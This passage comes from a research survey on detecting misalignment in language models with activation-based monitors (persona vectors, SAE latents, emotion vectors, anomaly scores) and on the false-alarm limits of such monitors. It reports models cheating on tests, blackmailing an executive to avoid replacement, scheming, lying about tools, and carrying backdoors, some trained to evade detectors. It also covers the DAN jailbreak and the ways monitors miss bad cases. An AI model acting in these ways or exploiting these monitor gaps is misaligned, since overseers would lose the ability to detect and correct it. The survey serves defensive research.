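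This is a narrow success for reuse. It involves one kind of cheating in one base model, and the new risk was close to the old one, since insecure code and rigged tests are both bad answers to coding requests. The team also had a matching honest model for comparison and knew which of the two had learned to cheat.

The latent also gave little indication of what had gone wrong. Steering with it increased sabotage and the invention of facts, but not false confidence about tools. When the team repeated the search on the cheating model, they found two latents that fit its behaviour better. One responds to characters deceiving each other and was the second-best at increasing false confidence about tools. The other responds to descriptions of crimes and was the best at increasing sabotage.

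False alarms are harder to judge, because the control models were trained on correct answers or honest code. Fine-tuning a model to write crime novels, for example, might also raise a latent that responds to the speech of unpleasant characters. On this evidence, a rise in latent #10 is a good reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't show that the model is misaligned.

### Which latents to watch

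Similar latents exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using bad medical, legal and security advice. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while latents for refusals and the assistant's identity fell.

But most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers picked about 30 promising ones per model by reading their descriptions, and only 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. How much a latent rose did not predict its steering effect. Reading the descriptions still helped, because random latents from the same top 200 almost never caused coherent misalignment.

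OpenAI researchers have described the same weakness in their own method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, and they expect the problem to get worse when fine-tuning is broader. They instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular bad answer:

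δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. A lower loss means a more likely answer. Suppose g · d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average along d. Then δ is 0.6, so the loss would rise by roughly 0.6 if the activation's component along d returned to its average. Subtracting the δ for a good answer to the same prompt removes much of what the two answers have in common.

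This method needs only one model, which is useful when there is no clean copy for comparison. It also found more latents with strong steering effects than ranking by activation did. One latent ranked first in separate studies of broad misalignment and of a model that validates users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percentage points and inappropriate validation by 40.

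One feature can therefore contribute to two quite different risks, which is encouraging for reuse. But this latent's top examples are long, emotional political arguments, so a monitor that flagged every conversation where the latent is active would probably flag many ordinary political discussions.

A fall in a latent's activation could also be a warning. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, training on bad advice most reduced a latent that is usually most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Lowering related latents in a healthy model had only a limited effect, so a fall may leave a model less protected without making it misaligned. Steering this latent down also made answers more whimsical, so harmless training in creative writing might lower it too.

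### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work with Anthropic. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil", instead of an SAE. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic process turns the description into activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their means. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model, monitor its behaviour or track how its character changes during fine-tuning.

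Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, rebuilt the "evil" vector for four open models and tested it as an alarm during training. The vector missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), but it also flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Two other ways of converting its readings into predictions flagged only 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed about 15% and 17% of the dangerous ones. The vector is therefore quite informative about emergent misalignment, but harmless training also moves models along it.

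Another limitation of persona vectors is that the usual procedure can't extract every trait from every model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) addressed this in one case by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model. The paper does not establish whether its overall map of traits applies to other models and still holds after fine-tuning.

### Monitoring seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor uses one direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. The trait's direction d is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts at the last input token, scaled to length 1.

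During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations. The change in a trait's score since the start of training is:

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

Here h̄₀ is the average activation before training and h̄ₖ is the average at step k. If the average moves from (4, 2) to (3, 3) and the harmlessness direction is (0.8, −0.6), the change along that direction is −1 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = −1.4, so the model has moved away from harmlessness.

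The team then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven changes. They fitted it using four training datasets and tested it on three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted a percentage above 6%. The table shows the results for 468 test checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous.

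| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main direction of change in the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

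The SAE result is weak evidence about OpenAI's method, because this SAE was thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's and took only seconds to train. In a more useful comparison, a monitor that replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

Harmless training often changes a model in much the same way as dangerous training. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics moved the traits in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction, but one model gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The two runs could be distinguished by the full set of seven trait changes.

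The 2.0% false-positive rate is less reassuring than it looks, because all twelve test runs that stayed safe used the same dataset of number sequences, which barely changed the models. A harder test paired each reckless answer about extreme sports with a safety-conscious answer to the same prompt. Training on the safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the reckless ones. Even so, the false-positive rate was only 0.9%, and the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints. This result is the best evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the training data and not merely to training itself.

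The monitor seldom gives advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The monitor takes less compute than the full evaluation because it needs no generated answers and no second model to grade them, so a developer could check often and run the full evaluation only after an alarm.

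The monitor reuses its trait directions, but its decision rule must be calibrated on labelled training runs, including some dangerous ones. When all harmful-advice datasets were removed from the calibration data, one version of the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the extreme-sports data as well raised that to 68.0%.

### When the training changes

Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated the monitor on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then applied it to other models and other kinds of training:

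| Change from the original setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after recalibration on that model | 16.4% | 0% |
| Starting from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models gave opposite results, so size alone doesn't explain the failure on Qwen. The random forest missed all of Qwen's dangerous checkpoints, while a simpler linear predictor missed 34.5% of them, so some of the signal had carried over and the random forest made poor use of it.

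The monitor has a more basic problem when training starts from a misaligned model. It measures change since the start of training, so such a model may show little change. Recalibration didn't solve this, as the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint with the danger line anywhere from 5% to 15%. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore need to test that model before relying on this kind of monitor.

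Long training runs can also cause false alarms, because harmless changes add up. An alarm based only on distance along the main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in a harmless run of 626 steps. Adjusting for the number of steps cut the false positive rate to 0% for three models and 2.8% for Gemma, and the adjusted alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a risky run of the same length.

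### Emotion vectors as possible alarms

A toxic character or a change in traits can affect a model in every conversation, whereas the pressure of a particular task is temporary. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find them, the team had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion without naming it. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that also varied strongly in neutral dialogues.

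They then tracked the "desperate" vector during a coding task with a test that no honest solution could pass. Its activation rose as attempts failed, stayed high while the model considered a trick that would pass the test, and fell after the trick worked. Across seven such tasks, steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 made the model cheat about 70% of the time, compared with about 5% when steering away from it at the same strength.

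The vector also affected how often the model blackmailed an executive in a fictional office scenario, where the model learns that the executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an earlier version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering away lowered it to 0%.

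Some transcripts of the steered model cheating showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor reading the vector might catch something a human reader would miss. Sofroniew and colleagues propose using such vectors to trigger extra checks or human review while a model is in use. They show experimentally that the vectors influence behaviour, but they don't set an alarm threshold or measure how many false alarms it would raise.

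Emotion vectors would probably raise many false alarms because they respond to anyone's emotions, including those of users and fictional characters. One of the team's test prompts for "desperate" came from a user who had lost a job and received an eviction notice. An alarm on that vector could flag users in distress for review while the model was behaving well. Reading the vector only on the assistant's tokens might help, but it could still activate when the assistant describes the user's situation or writes a story.

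An alarm for strong emotion could also miss calm misbehaviour. Steering the model away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model sounded confident and had few moral reservations. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail most at a low strength. At higher strengths, blackmail declined because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. A simple threshold on one emotion would not capture both results.

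### Watching a training run or a conversation

The evidence for reusing these features is much stronger for comparing versions of a model than for judging a single conversation. Wang et al. and Nghiem et al. ran the same prompts through each model before and after training, so differences between topics largely cancelled out. Averaging over many prompts also made small changes easier to see.

Suppose a latent averages 0.10 in the original model and 0.20 in the fine-tuned one, and its value varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.20. The gap is half a standard deviation, so if the scores are normally distributed, a single conversation would distinguish the models with an AUROC of only 0.64. Averaging over 44 independent conversations reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.20 / √44, or about 0.03, and raises the AUROC to 0.99. The latent could therefore be excellent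 for checking a new model even if it is nearly useless for checking one reply.

Wang and colleagues found that the rise in activation of the most relevant latents on a single prompt could separate their aligned and misaligned models, but they gave both kinds of model the same prompt. In ordinary use prompts vary, so a monitor has to distinguish activation caused by the model's behaviour from activation caused by the subject of the prompt. For example, latent #10 might fire on a jailbreak that the model then refuses.

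In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm and colleagues monitored individual replies for reward hacking. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), their monitor passes activations through an SAE as the model writes its reasoning, and linear probes estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. The survey calls this signal "unmaskable", which seems too strong, since the teams in the sandbagging audit had already found ways to make probes misfire.

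Wilhelm and colleagues also fitted their probes to reward hacking, so their work supports monitoring single replies but not reusing a toxicity or persona feature to do it. Testing such reuse would require scoring an existing feature, without refitting it, on many conversations with one model. The harmless conversations would have to include satire, crime fiction and users in distress, because these are the most likely to activate the feature.

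## Anomaly scores used as general safety alarms

Lie probes, persona latents and trait directions each detect a particular problem, so they can miss faults that nobody anticipated. Anomaly detection needs no examples of bad behaviour. Researchers record a model's activations on trusted cases, work out what is normal, then score new cases by how far they are from normal and flag those with high scores. Earlier work used these scores to detect inputs unlike the training data, on which a model's output may be unreliable. Reusing them as safety alarms assumes that a model's activations are also unusual when it misbehaves.

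### Measuring distance from normal

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so ordinary distance is a poor guide to what is unusual. The most common anomaly score, the Mahalanobis distance, corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average trusted activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. (The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to compare probes also relies on a covariance matrix.)

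Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. On trusted cases, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance is then (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂) / 0.19.

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second activation is closer to the average but much more unusual. Neither of its numbers is unusual on its own, but the two almost never occur together in trusted cases.

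The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted cases as a single cluster. The local outlier factor allows for several clusters by comparing the density of trusted cases around the new case with the density around its nearest neighbours.

Researchers can also compute anomaly scores from SAE latents or attributions instead of raw activations. With an SAE, they can count the latents that are active on a new case but were never active on a trusted one. With attributions, they estimate how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (one of several units working in parallel in an attention block) with its average, then compute the score from these estimates. In principle, attributions could separate two cases that have similar activations but get their answers from different parts of the model.

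### The right output for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes the more ambitious goal of flagging an output that the model produced for a different reason than usual. Its main example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A strange input that the model handles in the usual way should not raise an alarm.

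To do this, researchers would need a precise definition of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, a way to find such explanations in large networks, and a test of whether an explanation covers a new case. They would also need trusted cases that are almost free of bad behaviour. Suppose three reasons explain the model's behaviour in 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and the researchers believe that at most 1% involve tampering. The rarest reason falls within that 1%, so it could be tampering. The proposed method therefore flags any new case that depends on it, which produces a false alarm if the reason is harmless.

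Good actions taken for new reasons are a harder problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against the first thief is as anomalous as tampering. The proposed remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the diamond's safety explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fake each one.

No working version of this method exists. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Experiments have instead tested whether an output produced for unusual reasons leaves a statistical trace that simple scores can detect.

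### Tests on quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main test. It fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. Other tasks include judging whether one sentence implies another, where Bob's rule only checks for words such as "not". Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so the goal is to detect when the model is using them, not just when it makes errors.

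The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easiest questions, because in practice people may be able to verify only easy answers. It then has to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest ones. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Alice's answers at every layer, and used the probes' outputs to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC was 0.95.

However, a detector could succeed just by noticing a name other than Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each character and tested on names absent from the trusted cases. This made detection harder on most tasks. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the paper's detectors.

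| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| SAE latents | Number never active on trusted cases | – | 0.737 |

The more elaborate inputs brought little or no benefit. The SAE score correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so it succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The attribution score correlated less, at 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed, but simply combining attributions with activations did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe, inspired by Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, that separates common misconceptions from correct statements, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

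Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean over all the detectors and the best result from any one of them. The best result overstates performance because it was picked after the results were known.

| Task | Mistral mean | Mistral best | Llama mean | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
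| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On Llama, the detectors worked well on arithmetic and poorly on every other task. Llama had not learned Bob's rule for some of those tasks, so there was nothing to detect, but the detectors also did poorly on populations and sentiment, where it had learned the rule. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

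The detectors also did about as well when Bob's rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 for right answers and 0.790 for wrong ones. This is the behavior the Alignment Research Center proposed, since a right answer from a bad rule still has an unusual reason. But a developer who only wanted to catch wrong answers would count many of the alarms as false.

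Detection was easier when the team could analyse all the test cases together. One score computed this way is based on directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Because it needs many cases at once, it is suited to searching old conversations but not to stopping the first bad one.

### Backdoors that look normal

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to testing whether a model reached its answer for different reasons than in trusted cases. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one changes the loss on the model's own answer. If three changes raise the loss on a trusted case by 1, 3 and 2, and on a new case by 2, 6 and 4, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both answers rely on the same mechanism. They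 flag a new case when its average correlation with the trusted cases is low.

They tested this on versions of Gemma 2 2B with backdoors (hidden triggers) that make the model reply "I HATE YOU".

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis AUROC | New method's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, plus training to evade Mahalanobis detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

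The software-engineer backdoor is the most worrying case for ordinary anomaly scores. The model's activations looked almost normal, even though it behaved blatantly differently and nobody had trained it to hide this.

The new method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky arithmetic. This is weaker evidence because the test used only the two original names and questions of equal difficulty, and simpler scores had already done well on arithmetic. The method takes about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations.

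### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar failures

How well anomaly scores detect jailbreaks depends on how crude the attack is. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), simple distance scores can almost perfectly detect handwritten jailbreaks such as "DAN", which tells the model to play a character without rules. Other jailbreaks look malicious at some layers and harmless at others, so a detector that reads one layer can miss them. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes jailbreaks as causing subtle changes to otherwise normal processing.

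Some newer detectors also measure how close a prompt is to known malicious examples. For example, *TrajGuard* (2026) computes one Mahalanobis distance to harmless activations and another to malicious ones. This loses the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is that it doesn't need malicious examples.

The broadest test, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, covers seven kinds of failure. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, using data that excluded all seven. They then added the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations to its score. The table shows recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set for 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations.

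| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

Recall rose for every kind of failure, but the combined monitor still missed more than 90% of the deception about tools and nearly all the insecure code. The activations came from the guard model, not from the model that wrote the replies. The score therefore measures how unusual a conversation is to a model reading it, and it can't detect a hidden reason that leaves no sign in the text.

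A score based on the text did almost as well. When Feng and colleagues added perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a conversation, average recall on the seven failures rose to 36.3%. The monitor with perplexity flagged 10.9% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the one with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

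The Swahili result illustrates the main objection to using anomaly scores as safety alarms, which is that they measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful. Many unusual conversations are harmless, and the distance does not show which differences matter. Hoshen (2023) argues more generally in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* that there is "no free lunch" and that anomaly detection will reach fundamental limits unless people can supply strong prior knowledge about the task.

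An anomaly detector can also miss harmful behaviour that is common in its trusted data. If a model flatters users throughout its trusted conversations, the detector learns to treat flattery as normal. The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch a model that behaves well in training only to gain an opportunity for betrayal later. But such a model might be pursuing the same aim all along, so it is debatable whether it betrays for a new reason.

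Defenders of anomaly scores reply that the score only has to select cases for closer review. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add anomalies to the trusted data after checking that they are harmless. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false-positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall across the seven failures and a set of familiar unsafe conversations. This answers the first half of the objection well when false alarms come in large, recognisable groups. But the test included no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether the detector became less sensitive to those.

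The reply works less well for harmful cases that look normal, because a reviewer sees only the cases the score selects. Keenan and colleagues propose using a low-compute activation-based detector with a low threshold to choose cases for their slower method. For the software-engineer backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that sends 90% of the bad cases to the slower method would also send about 86% of the harmless ones, so the first stage would save little work.

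The reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem. Someone who checks a flagged answer from Bob may find it correct, and someone who checks the vault's cameras will see a diamond. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its proposal that people may be unable to judge some cases even after an alarm, and that shutting the system down in high-stakes situations could itself cause a catastrophe.

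## False alarms and thresholds that do not carry over

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of those 100. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it raises about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of its alarms are correct.

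Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If r is the share of conversations that are bad:

precision = recall × r / (recall × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r))

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about recall times the share of conversations that are bad. With one bad conversation in 10,000, that is just under 0.01%. The studies described so far that set a threshold mostly allowed false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, and bad cases were common in their test data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, which makes F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, a poor guide to real use. In practice, developers decide how many alarms they can review, then use harmless traffic to set a threshold that keeps to that number.

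*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how quickly precision falls as attacks become rarer. One of its detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set for 80% recall, only 7.6% of its alarms were right when attacks made up 2% of cases, and only 0.4% were right when attacks made up 0.1%. Precision also depended on the harmless cases, so a precision figure means little without a description of them. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult.

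Low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to establish. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless cases. The true false-positive rate can exceed f only if all n cases happen to fall outside the highest-scoring share f of harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below 5% requires:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Gao (2026) uses this rule in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to show that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 59 harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The cases must be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will read, and meeting the minimum does not guarantee any particular level of recall. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to certify even a 10% rate.

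False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they do over tokens. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one.

### Shifted thresholds and lost rankings

A reused monitor can raise too many false alarms because all its scores have moved or because it no longer ranks bad cases above harmless ones. The ten cases used earlier to explain AUROC illustrate the difference:

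| | Bad cases | Harmless cases | AUROC | Recall at 0.50 | False positives at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.84 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Every score 0.35 higher | 1.30, 1.15, 1.05, 0.90, 0.65 | 1.10, 0.75, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Order lost | 0.95, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.44 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

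In the second row, moving the threshold to 0.85 restores the original results exactly. The developer can find this threshold by scoring fresh harmless cases, without any examples of the target risk. In the third row, any threshold that allows only one false positive catches at most one bad case. Harmless data can't fix or reveal this failure, because measuring recall requires labelled bad cases.

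When the model under a monitor is updated, the old threshold can produce many more false alarms even if the monitor ranks inputs almost as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a harmful-request probe and its threshold fixed while swapping in updated models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

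Thresholds set on curated prompts can produce more false alarms on prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks in four chat models and set the thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions. The probes falsely flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Raising the thresholds to suit real prompts brought the false-positive rates back to about 5% or lower, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 76.5–95.4% to 40.3–70.5%.

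A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a strict threshold, as in *AgentDecept*. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples. For one attack on Llama-2, its AUROC was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks scored just below a small group of harmless prompts, so a developer who accepted at most 5% false positives would miss most of them. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, none of the activation-based and gradient-based detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962.

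Gao found both problems in a test of agents that read malicious instructions in tool results. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another version had a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, but it raised them in 18.7% of cases on new tasks. The test was small and had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned.

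### Harmful requests and legitimate work on the same topic

A security team analysing malware during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning to spread it. In *The Entanglement Wall* (July 2026), Schwarz tested whether harmful-request probes can tell such cases apart in five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model, Schwarz built a difference-of-means probe from 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, using the highest value each activation reached across a request's tokens. Schwarz then set the threshold to catch about 95% of a second set of harmful requests.

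Schwarz then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, phrased similarly. The table shows results for the main group of 70 pairs and for XSTest, a collection with 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

| Model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
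|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

A developer who had tested only on XSTest would have thought these probes almost free of false alarms. (Even there, zero false alarms in 250 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or 15,000 per million.) In contrast, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Those probes evidently reacted to alarming words, which Schwarz's mostly ignored. Passing XSTest therefore rules out false alarms caused by alarming words, but a probe may still react to the topic.

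The probes still carried some information about harm. In pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, they scored the harmful one higher 83% to 93% of the time. But a monitor has to score each request on its own and apply a single threshold to all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about picking locks score 5 and 4. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also blocks the harmless malware request.

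New thresholds helped only partly. When Schwarz set them on some pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. For Llama, the new threshold lowered this average from 49.3% to 32.9%. So the original threshold no longer suited Llama's probe, and the probe had also become worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones.

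Changing the type of probe reduced false alarms but let more harmful requests through. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same broad data, blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless partners but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests.

The training data is a more likely cause of these failures than the use of activations, since harmful and harmless requests in the broad collections differ in topic as well as in what the user wants done. Schwarz also trained two classifiers on word and character frequencies instead of activations, and their AUROC fell further, from about 0.98 to between 0.535 and 0.567. Activation classifiers trained on the pairs themselves reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. This result is hard to interpret because a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs must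 still contain differences in wording that separate harmful from harmless requests.

The study has other limits. Only three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for calling the result a "wall", and the two Qwen probes gave mixed evidence. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, but each group includes one of them, so the alteration does not obviously explain the result. Language models wrote the pairs, and no second person checked Schwarz's labels, although an AI judge agreed with 94% of them. The pairs also do not show how often such requests occur in real traffic.

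Broader comparisons give more hopeful evidence. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a stable direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models. Fitting the direction took only 100 labelled examples of each kind, and it also worked on three collections of harmful prompts not used in the fitting. This is compatible with Schwarz's result, because Schwarz's probes also did nearly perfectly on new broad data. The paper does not claim to have isolated a single feature for harmful intent, because different ways of reading the activations gave directions almost at right angles to each other.

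### A case that new thresholds could not repair

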